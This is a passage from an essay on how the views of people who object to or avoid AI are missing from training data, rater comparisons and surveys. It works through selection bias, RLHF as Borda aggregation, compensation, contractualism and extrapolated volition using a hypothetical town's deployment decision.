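Most workers have no union that can win such clauses and depend more on politicians. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify what politicians said about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were about encouraging and investing in AI, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and only 2.3% about compensating people who lose out.

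The weavers' demand for protection and the dockworkers' demand for payment have few advocates in parliament. Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restriction. Radical-right parties sided with those that favour adoption, although earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right. So a learner that inferred workers' views on AI from the speeches of the parties they vote for could conclude the opposite of what many of them think. The speeches also provide little evidence, since even in 2026 fewer than 1% were about AI and work.

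In 2025 Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported a survey in which 31% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy. The survey's examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, though the word suggests something more like frame-breaking. An employee might refuse because the tool is bad or because she fears for her job. Writer also sells help with AI adoption, so it has an interest in persuading managers that they have an adoption problem.

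Asking workers about particular tasks is more informative. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs after considering whether they enjoyed them and whether they might lose work to automation. On average they favoured automating 46% of the 844 tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17%.

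These workers mostly wanted to hand over the dull parts of a job and keep the parts that made it feel like their own. That preference could reflect what they valued or a prediction about their job security, because the interesting tasks are often also the ones that justify a salary. Their answers also depended on what they expected to happen to the time they saved. A tax preparer may be glad to let AI book her appointments if she expects to spend the extra hour with clients, but not if she expects her firm to cut tax preparers.

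## Whose judgments reach a model in training

Workers can say which parts of their jobs they want to keep, but the companies that train chatbots mostly ask other people about other things. Human opinions enter a model's training through the text it learns from, comparisons by paid raters, feedback from users and principles written by developers. At most of these points, people who think the company should not deploy the model are absent or have no way to say so.

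### Text from the web

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Objections enter most freely at this stage because the text includes petitions, strike demands and angry letters about data centres that people wrote without waiting for a developer to ask. But this stage teaches the model to predict such writing, not to act on it, and the model can usually write equally good speeches for and against a data centre.

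People who write little online are mostly missing from training data, and some objectors deliberately keep their work out of it. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. One said, "I don't put my art online anymore," and now shares it only from person to person, partly to keep it away from AI companies. Another had seen fan-fiction writers put notices above their stories asking companies not to train on them. If companies comply, models will also learn less about what those writers care about, as they will about anyone who succeeds in withholding their work.

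### Ratings and feedback

The next stage uses people's comparisons of a model's outputs. The raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). Few people who reject AI on principle are likely to take a job improving it.

Someone who objects to a use of AI could not express that objection even if she took a job as a rater, because comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose one rater thinks two machine-written summaries of a patient's file are worth 5 and 3. Another thinks no machine should read the file, and values them at −95 and −97. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both raters will tend to pick the first summary, and the reward model will learn the same thing from each. Hiring more raters would not help, because comparisons do not record whether an output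 is better than no output at all.

A partial exception occurs when one of the two outputs declines the task, because a rater who thinks chatbots should not act as therapists can prefer that one. Enough such choices could teach a model to turn down requests for therapy. But the developer decides which outputs raters see, and a model that declines some requests is still deployed.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison doesn't record the rater's reasons, or whether she is choosing for herself or for the public. A rater may enjoy a machine-written poem but think that publishers should not sell such poems, and she has only one click to express both opinions.

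User feedback comes from an even narrower group, because people who stop using chatbots also stop rating them.

People who keep using AI may not approve of it either. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 job seekers between June and September 2024 for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026). One had asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for in applicants for a particular job. She thought employers' AI systems could reject the best candidates for not using the right buzzwords. If she rated ChatGPT's answer highly, the rating would show that she found the keywords useful, but not that she wanted employers to screen people this way.

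### The principles that developers write

Some developers also write down how a model should behave and train it on the document. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reported that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. One sentence in it could therefore affect far more of a model's behaviour than one rater's judgments. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reported that outside experts and earlier versions of Claude gave feedback on the constitution.

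In the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might disagree with its strategy and writes that "many good, wise, and reasonable humans disagree with Anthropic in this respect". It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and calls its own strategy a bet that taking part is better than abstaining.

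Anthropic concedes that its critics can be wise and reasonable, so it cannot easily treat all their objections as confusion. But the passage does not say what difference those objections should make. It does say that if Claude did not want to work for Anthropic at all, the company would want to know and might change its approach, though it would weigh this against its commercial strategy. The passage includes no similar offer to the humans who disagree.

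Claude takes instructions from its principals, the constitution's term for Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. A person who refuses to use AI is none of these, but her interests still count because, under the constitution, Claude should care about everyone its actions affect and aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can accept. Her arguments may also reach users through Claude, which should by default represent several perspectives where people lack a moral consensus. A Joliet resident who asked it about the referendum, for example, should get a fair account of the case against data centres.

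The constitution treats refusal as valuable in one setting. Anthropic points out that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals can stop them. It worries that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary, so it wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures too, even if Anthropic asks. This concerns illegitimate power, and a company does not seize power illegitimately just by selling a lawful product that many people oppose.

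In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany criticises the constitution for addressing Claude first and says it seems to underplay its effects on people. A document written for a model can still protect people, but they will find it harder to challenge if they can't easily follow it.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it says has changed in response to what it has learned about users' preferences, new capabilities, and public feedback. Of these, only the public feedback could include the views of non-users.

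### When missing people think differently

Leaving people out of a dataset distorts an average only if they differ from the people in it. If a computer fault deleted a tenth of a survey's answers at random, the results would hardly change. But people who refuse AI are missing from data about its users because of their opinion of AI, which is what a value learner is meant to learn.

Suppose that 70% of a town's residents use AI and 60% of them approve of a deployment. The other 30% don't use it, and 10% of them approve. Data from users would put approval at 60%, but the figure for the town is

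0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

so most people in the data approve and most people in the town do not. The error of 15 points is the share of residents who are missing (0.3) multiplied by the gap between the two groups (50 points). Collecting more data from users doesn't reduce it. A million of them would only give the wrong answer more precisely.

Statisticians can correct for people who are scarce in the data by giving each person a weight of

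1 ÷ (the probability of being in the data)

Say the town has 1,000 residents, and a survey reaches half of the users but only a tenth of the non-users.

| | Residents | Answered the survey | Approved | Weight | Approvals after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 350 | 210 | 2 | 420 |
| Non-users | 300 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Without weights, 213 of the 380 people approve, or 56%. With weights, 450 out of 1,000 approve, which gives the correct figure of 45%. Weighting also makes the estimate less stable, because each non-user stands for ten people, so one more approval among them would raise it by one percentage point.

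If non-users have no chance of being in the data, their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there would be no responses from them to weight. The survey would then show only that approval in the town is between 42%, if no non-users approve, and 72%, if they all do, so we couldn't tell whether a majority approves.

Developers could weight users by age, education and so on until the sample resembled the whole population. A retired teacher who uses AI would then stand in for retired teachers who don't. This works only if people who are alike in those ways hold the same opinions whether or not they use AI, and there is reason to doubt that. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about how developers should adjust what AI systems produce. Experience with AI helped predict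 people's answers, more strongly in Germany, where fewer people use it. A sample of users can therefore mislead even on questions about how AI should behave, perhaps most in countries where users are least typical.

### Attempts to ask more people

Developers know that their usual sources are narrow, and several have tried to widen them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and to suggest their own. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, and this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The work, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed that public votes can change a model. People who disliked chatbots could take part, but they could not vote on whether to have one.

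PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, drew on a wider group of people. It contains survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries and their conversations with language models. Researchers can use it to study or train models, but it was not collected to change a particular model. Participants had to talk to AI systems, which would have deterred the people who most firmly refuse to use them.

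OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to change a company's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four prewritten answers, explained their ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical.

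People who don't use AI could join this study if they read English, and they could write in their explanations that a machine should not be answering the question. But they still had to rank the four answers, and OpenAI compared only those rankings with the Model Spec's. The 80% therefore covers people who would have preferred none of the four. OpenAI acknowledges other limits, including that it chose the prompts, that participants did not weigh one principle against another, and that it never showed them the final proposals.

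To avoid ready-made answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's participants wrote when the survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request (49%), and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other value. People meant different things by truthfulness, such as citing experts or stating unpopular views. Of the about 15% who mentioned how human the AI should seem, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not, with a few worrying that it might replace human relationships.

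Open questions give people more room, but this one still assumes that there will be an AI to instruct. Only 11 of the 1,500 answers asked the AI to protect the environment. When Americans explained their opposition to data centres in their own words in 2026, they most often mentioned water, resources and the environment. The comparison is rough because the samples and dates differ, but people probably don't think of a data centre's water supply when asked what personality a chatbot should have. The answers averaged only about 40 words, and two people who sorted the same answers into values agreed only moderately. The analysis did not itself change any model.

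A large sample doesn't solve the problem either. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. About 67% viewed AI positively overall, and the figure was at least 60% in every country. Anthropic says the results inform how it builds Claude.

To take part, someone who refuses to use AI would have had to open an account and explain the refusal to a chatbot. Anthropic warns that participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interview asked about their hopes before their concerns. The interviews still include people whom AI has harmed, such as a technical support specialist who lost a job because the employer wanted to replace them with an AI system. The interviews show what worries people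 who use AI, but the 67% figure can't tell us how many people in the world approve of it.

Another Anthropic survey did include people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would take jobs, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. They were much less likely than the public to say that AI development should slow down or stop, but about as likely to want the government involved (74%, against 71% of everyone). A sample of these heavy users alone would therefore have understated public support for slowing or stopping AI development, but would have come close on support for government involvement.

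This survey also let people express views close to an objection to AI deployment. It asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 27% put slowing its development for safety among their top three choices. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, the lowest share for any institution listed. YouGov drew the sample from an online panel, so people without internet access had no chance of being included, but Anthropic weighted the sample to match all Americans aged 16 and over, including them. The company linked the findings to its policy proposals, such as mandatory safety testing, but announced no change to Claude in response.

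### What refusers would have added

Interviews with people who avoid AI give some idea of what the other sources miss. Taylor and colleagues invited artists with positive or negative attitudes to AI, but most who replied were critical. These respondents are too few and too unusual to represent artists in general, but they can still show what reasons people have for refusing AI.

Many artists wanted companies to ask permission before training on their work. One thought that a model trained only on work used with consent would be more ethical, so consent might remove much of this artist's objection. Another agreed that consent would help, but feared that people would still use the models to make images that demean others. The artist who stopped posting work online did not trust companies to respect an opt-out, so a new privacy setting would not have changed that artist's behaviour.

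Others cared more about what happens to workers. Several minded private use of AI much less than commercial use. One artist made what she called a "deliberate" decision not to use AI, because developers had trained the models on people's work without consent. Another had used ChatGPT once, to explain a technical concept, and felt guilty because she valued the work of writers and artists. A usage log would show her only as an occasional user with a question about technology.

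How often these artists used AI was a poor guide to their opinion of it. Of the eight who never used it, seven disliked it and one was neutral. The six who rarely used it ranged from strongly disliking it to liking it. A value learner would misjudge some of the rare users if it treated rare use as mild interest, and at least one non-user if it treated non-use as opposition.

The blind and low-vision job seekers raise a kind of objection that would be missing even from a complete record of users, because it concerns a system that other people use on them. One avoided AI while applying for jobs, hoping to help set a standard that employers would follow. This applicant feared that an automated filter would reject everyone who doesn't drive, while a person reading the applications might still call them for an interview.

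An employer who tested two screening systems would probably judge them by how well they picked candidates and how much time they saved. The rejected applicants would not rate them. These applicants object partly because they expect errors, which a better system might remove. They may also want a person to decide. Imteyaz and colleagues spoke to another job seeker who disliked having her worth depend on getting past a series of automated gates, and a more accurate system might not change that.

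### Predicting what absent people think

It would be cheaper to have a model guess what absent people would say than to ask them. Researchers describe a person to the model, such as a 60-year-old farmer who has never used a chatbot, and have it answer survey questions as that person.

Such guesses can be accurate when the model has a lot of information about the person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Models given the transcripts predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the method starts with a long conversation with an AI, which many refusers would decline.

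Later results are less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people's answers with those of models given extensive data about each person. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's.

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) found a similar flattening in models that responded as members of demographic groups. The models also sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. One likely reason is that web text rarely identifies its author, so much of what a model can associate with "blind person" comes from sighted people.

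Flattening can do harm even when the average looks about right. In the example town, 90% of the 300 non-users disapprove of the deployment. A model that gave the most likely answer for each of them would predict that all 300 disapprove, which puts approval in the town at 42% instead of 45%. That error is small, but the prediction leaves out the 30 non-users who approve and any information about how they differ from the rest. If the model also predicted the same reason for the other 270 non-users, developers might offer privacy settings to people who were worried about jobs.

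The guesses might also lean towards AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when people asked for advice, and that they overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. The salary result is better evidence of bias, because salary estimates can be checked against actual salaries, while AI may be a good choice for some people who ask. These results are a reason to check whether models also misjudge what objectors think, though they don't show that models do.

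Researchers can check a model's predictions about absent people by asking some of them. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of the town's non-users approve, which would put approval in the town at 49.5%. If researchers then interview a random sample of non-users and find that only 10% approve, they can lower the prediction for non-users by 15 percentage points, which brings the figure for the town back to 45%.

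Once the interviews are done, the model adds little unless it predicts individuals well. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the interview answers, even the best way of combining the two would reduce the number of interviews needed by only about 4%.

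## Rules for weighing objections against benefits

Even if researchers interviewed every resident of a town, including those who never use AI, someone would still have to turn their different opinions into one decision. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) divides this task into three questions: whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that developers can't leave these questions to the AI system, because the answers determine how the system would reach any conclusion.

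Suppose a town of 100 adults is considering an AI system to decide applications for housing, benefits and permits. Sixty have simple cases and would each gain 3 units of wellbeing from quicker decisions. The other forty have unusual circumstances and would each lose 4 units, because no official would hear them. The town could also limit the system by keeping a few officials for anyone who asks. The sixty would then each gain 2, because the town would save less money, and the forty would each lose 1, because they would wait longer for an official than they do now. Without the system, nobody would gain or lose anything.

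### Who counts

If the town adds up the gains and losses, limited deployment comes first with 80 units, followed by full deployment with 20 and no deployment with 0. But a developer who learned only from people who already apply online might hear from none of the forty. Full deployment would then win by 180 to 120. Baum describes a similar problem with a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Faster driving can cause more pollution, but the people who breathe it have no say in the car's speed.

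People who have not been born yet can't answer a survey. Baum thinks designers have to give them standing from the start, because people alive today tend to care less about the future than about the present. Future residents could easily decide the outcome. Full deployment has the largest sum if 61 of them would gain as much as the sixty do, but the town should have no system if 81 of them would lose as much as the forty do.

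Future residents would need a proxy to speak for them. This is difficult because what they want will partly depend on what the town decides now. They may not miss the officials if they grow up with the system, or mind the wait if they grow up without it. The proxy could focus on interests that depend less on upbringing, such as being able to get a wrong decision corrected.

People's choices today would be a risky basis for inferring how much weight to give future people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's annual discount rates, which measure how much less they value something for each year they have to wait, ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 22 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

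### Votes, sums and the worst-off

Even if the town decides to count only its 100 current adults and measures their gains and losses correctly, the result still depends on the aggregation rule. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last.

| | Full deployment | Limited deployment | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
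| Each of the sixty | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Each of the forty | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| First-choice votes | **60** | 0 | 40 |
| Borda points | **120** | 100 | 80 |
| Sum of gains and losses | 20 | **80** | 0 |
| Result for whoever does worst | −4 | −1 | **0** |

Full deployment wins by majority vote and by Borda count, limited deployment wins by sum, and no deployment wins under a rule that protects whoever does worst.

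Majority vote ignores how much people gain or lose. Its defenders can reply that nobody knows this reliably, and that a voter can't gain influence by exaggerating. Summing reported gains and losses is vulnerable to both errors and exaggeration. If the forty really lose less than half of what they report, full deployment has the largest sum. A single resident could make the option of no deployment win by reporting a loss of 10,000 from any deployment.

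One way to limit exaggeration is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Limited deployment still wins, with 70 points to 60 for full deployment and 40 for none. But the scale gives a resident who might lose her home the same influence as one who finds the new forms slightly annoying.

The case for protecting the worst-off comes from a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) explains that the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi drew different conclusions from it. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. In the town, this person would choose limited deployment, which is worth 0.8 units on average. Rawls thought the choosers would allow only inequalities that benefit the least advantaged.

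Rawls was concerned with how well off people are overall, and with a society's basic institutions rather than each council decision. If the least advantaged were instead the people who lose most from a decision, the rule would be absurd, because one resident's trivial loss could block large gains for everyone else. Suppose the forty start at 10 units and the sixty at 0. Full deployment would leave the poorest residents with 3, limited deployment with 2 and no deployment with 0. Protecting the worst-off would now favour full deployment, so the rule doesn't always favour objectors.

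### What a reward model does with strong objections

Developers who use RLHF have already chosen an aggregation rule, even if they don't know it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons of people who disagree ranks options by their Borda counts. An option's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

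If the town's residents compare the three options without mistakes, every pair splits 60–40. Full deployment wins 60% of its comparisons on average, limited deployment 50% and no deployment 40%. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would give the options scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, respectively. The scores would be the same if each of the forty lost 400 units instead of 4. Ordinary RLHF would not include the option of no deployment.

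Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

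The researchers also proved that no learning method can always recover the average utility of each option from such comparisons. In a second town, the sixty have the same gains as before, but the forty lose only 1 unit each from full deployment and 0.5 from limited deployment. Everyone ranks the options in the same order as in the first town, so the comparisons are identical. But full deployment now has the highest total, at 140 against 100 for limited deployment. Any method that learned only from comparisons would treat the two towns alike and be wrong about one of them.

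Pooling works better when disagreement is random and affects every option equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions of this kind, the reward model ranks options by their average utility. These conditions might roughly hold for raters choosing between two phrasings of an email, but they don't hold for the town, where full deployment divides people much more than no deployment does.

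People's mistakes can improve the result. In the noisy choice model with β = 1, the sixty pick full over limited deployment only 73% of the time, because they gain just 1 unit from it. The forty, who lose 3, pick it only 5% of the time. Limited deployment then wins 54% of its comparisons with full deployment and has the highest Borda count. But choice frequencies reflect the size of a loss only up to a point. The forty already choose no deployment over full deployment 98% of the time, so a hundredfold increase in their loss could raise this by only two percentage points. If residents choose more carefully (β = 2), full deployment wins again.

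The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a version of limited deployment with a worse website, which everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, a first choice gets 3 points. Full deployment now gets 180 points and limited deployment gets 200, so adding an option that nobody ranks first has changed the winner.

Raters can manipulate a Borda count too. If the forty pretend to prefer limited deployment to none, limited deployment gets 140 points and beats full deployment, which gets 120. They avoid the option they like least, but a value learner would conclude that all 100 residents prefer a limited system to no system. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers manipulation more broadly, including attempts to change who is in the population, for example through fertility policy.

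Underweighting strong preferences is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose that a reward model should instead estimate a range of scores for each output, which would show that full deployment divides people. Developers could then avoid outputs that score very badly with some raters. In their experiment, one such model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of the prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. But the method still learns from comparisons, so it couldn't distinguish a loss of 4 from a loss of 400 if residents made no mistakes.

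Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the best possible average by the average a method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. In the town, average utility on that scale is 0.60 under full deployment and 0.69 under limited deployment, so choosing full deployment gives a ratio of 1.14.

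The worst cases are far more serious. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 5 when β = 10. The best achievable average could therefore be five times what people get. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this bound when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the model close to its starting point, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, stays close to the bound in both settings.

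Nash learning has the better guarantee, but if residents made no mistakes, it would not help the forty. Full deployment beats each of the other options 60–40, so Nash learning would choose it as well.

### Paying the people who lose

The winners could also pay the losers. Suppose money can make up for any loss and is worth the same to everyone. Under full deployment, the sixty gain 180 units in total and the forty lose 160, so the sixty could cover the whole loss and still have 20 left. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests of this kind. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

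A payment that could have been made doesn't help anyone who didn't receive it. The West Coast dockworkers were paid for giving up their work rules, but most handloom weavers got nothing. The usual defence of the test is that governments make many decisions, so people who lose from one will probably gain from others. That defence is weak in the town, because people with unusual circumstances may lose every time an office automates its decisions.

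If the sixty actually had to compensate the forty, they would switch to preferring limited deployment. Each of the sixty would keep 1.33 units after paying compensation for limited deployment, compared with 0.33 for full deployment. The forty would lose nothing in either case.

It is hard to find out how much to pay. The forty have a reason to overstate their losses, and if they asked for more than 4.5 units each, the sixty could not afford full deployment. Some of the forty may have protected values and refuse any amount. If one of them does, the town has to either give that person a veto or go ahead without full compensation.

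Offering money can even increase opposition. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee described a survey in a part of Switzerland being considered for a nuclear waste facility. About half of residents said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added that everyone there would receive compensation, only about a quarter did. Some people may have seen accepting the facility as a civic duty and the money as a bribe. Others may have taken the offer as a sign that the facility was dangerous.

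### Norms that everyone could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected the idea that small gains to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Under contractualism, his theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, we compare that person's complaint with the complaints other individuals would have about the alternatives.

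Each of the forty can complain that they are 3 units worse off under full deployment than under limited deployment, while each of the sixty would lose only 1 unit by switching to limited deployment. Each of the sixty can complain that they are 2 units worse off with no system than under limited deployment, while each of the forty would lose only 1 unit by switching to limited deployment. Limited deployment is therefore the hardest option to reject. This simplifies Scanlon's theory, which also includes reasons that are not about wellbeing, such as whether a decision treats people fairly.

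The sum also favoured limited deployment, but contractualists would favour it even if the sixty people were 6 million. The best objection to this is that the number of people affected should sometimes matter. It seems wrong for one person's extra loss of 3 to outweigh an extra unit for each of 6 million others. Contractualists can reply that people are choosing a principle for many decisions, and that even someone who loses this time might accept one that allows modest losses for large total gains. But that reply is again least convincing for people who would lose nearly every time.

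Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply contractualism to AI, proposing that the people an AI system affects should negotiate norms for its role and that developers should align the system with these norms rather than with a sum of preferences. In the town, one norm might be that an official must review every refusal of housing. People could agree on this without agreeing on how to compare a quick decision with a fair hearing. They also suggest that some people should have a veto. Copyright holders, for instance, could refuse a model that writes copyrighted stories even if most users enjoyed it.

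People may not agree, and any agreement depends on what happens without one. If the council can't deploy anything until the forty consent, the sixty have to offer each of the forty at least 1 unit to accept limited deployment. If the council can deploy the full system anyway, the forty have to pay to limit it. Each of the sixty would want at least 1 unit for giving up full deployment, so each of the forty would have to pay at least 1.5. Both negotiations can end in limited deployment, but on these minimum terms each of the forty finishes with 0 in the first and −2.5 in the second.

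Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when people can't agree, developers could use norms people would agree to under fair conditions. They also think people will agree more easily on minimum safety standards than on how to rank every outcome. Both points are reasonable, but somebody still has to decide whether fair conditions include the right to reject the whole system. For example, a town's residents could agree on how an AI housing officer should behave without having decided whether the town should have one.

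### Learning the reasons behind an objection

None of the town's numbers show why the forty object. Alignment research often leaves out such reasons too. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review covered frequently cited papers published up to 2024, so newer work may do better.

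*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use "thick models of value", which would record what people care about, why, and how their values relate to each other. A preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from a considered belief, an addiction or pressure from other people. Written statements can also be hard to interpret. For example, "family values" may signal political loyalty or be shorthand for a position on child welfare.

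Moral Graph Elicitation starts with a question such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some people who first wanted the answer to quote the Bible later said the girl should have a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser, and a computer combines these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

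A thick model could help the town find an option that isn't in the table, which no method of adding up the table's numbers could do. If most of the forty object because a form has no room for their circumstances, an official could phone applicants before the system decides. That might remove most of their loss and keep most of the sixty's gain.

The model could filter out real objections. Moral Graph Elicitation leaves out criteria that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. If a housing officer objects because she would lose her salary, her reason might not count. The interviewer could ask what the salary is for, and she might say that it lets her look after her children, which would count. But recording only that value would omit the salary, which is what she asked for.

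Edelman and colleagues argue that other methods make similar choices without stating them, because researchers can't ask about every comparison and must decide which ones to use based on some idea of what matters. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rankings are neutral, but it doesn't show that the filter treats objectors fairly. The 89% figure can't show this either, because participants were discussing how a chatbot should answer, not whether people should use one. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

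### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, rather than on what they want now. In the essay's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. The AI would extend this reasoning to all of humanity by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agreed strongly enough.

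The proposal gives objections extra weight in two ways. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a minor, confused preference held by 60%. He also wrote that countering agreement should be easier than creating it, and that the process should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" His reason was that preventing a particular future takes less influence than steering everyone into one. In the town, the forty's objection would probably be enough to stop full deployment, as long as they would still object if better informed.

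But Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule later in the same essay. If change needs too much agreement, people may be unable to replace the programmers' original choices with something better. Yudkowsky therefore decided that the rule belonged in the starting design only if it did not cause this problem. The same concern applies to new technology. A rule that makes blocking easier than acting favours the status quo, and each of the sixty would miss out on 3 units.

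Baum objects that thinking longer can make people's values worse. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Yudkowsky's requirement of strong agreement answers this example fairly well, since few people would probably end up agreeing with Benatar. It is a weaker reply to Baum's other concern, that the result may depend on how long the AI imagines people thinking and whether they think alone or in groups, where discussion can correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

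Yudkowsky includes only people who are alive now and relies on them to care about their descendants. He also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Baum would probably think that including only living people protects future people too little, because living people might not care enough about them even after reflection.

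Nobody can carry out this extrapolation today, which makes it easy to misuse. A developer could say that the forty would welcome the system if they understood it, and the forty would have no way to prove otherwise. Britain's debate about GM crops gives some reason to doubt such a claim, since the recruits who studied the subject became more worried about the risks as well as more convinced of some benefits.

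Yudkowsky did not think people should extrapolate very far about what others would want, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere with other people "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. A council that overruled the forty because of what they would want if they knew more would be acting like that politician.

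## Refusal as a decision and not as data

A politician who overrules Fred might be right about Fred's deeper wishes. On the authority view, that would make no difference, because a public "no" is a decision by people who are entitled to make it, and others must respect it even if it was a mistake.

The usual comparison is with medicine. If a competent patient refuses an operation, the surgeon must not operate, even if she is 95% sure that it would save his life. She can learn from his refusal, perhaps that he is afraid of the anaesthetic, and she can try to persuade him. But she can't operate on the grounds that the benefits outweigh his refusal. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz called reasons like this exclusionary, because they rule out acting on certain other reasons instead of being weighed against them.

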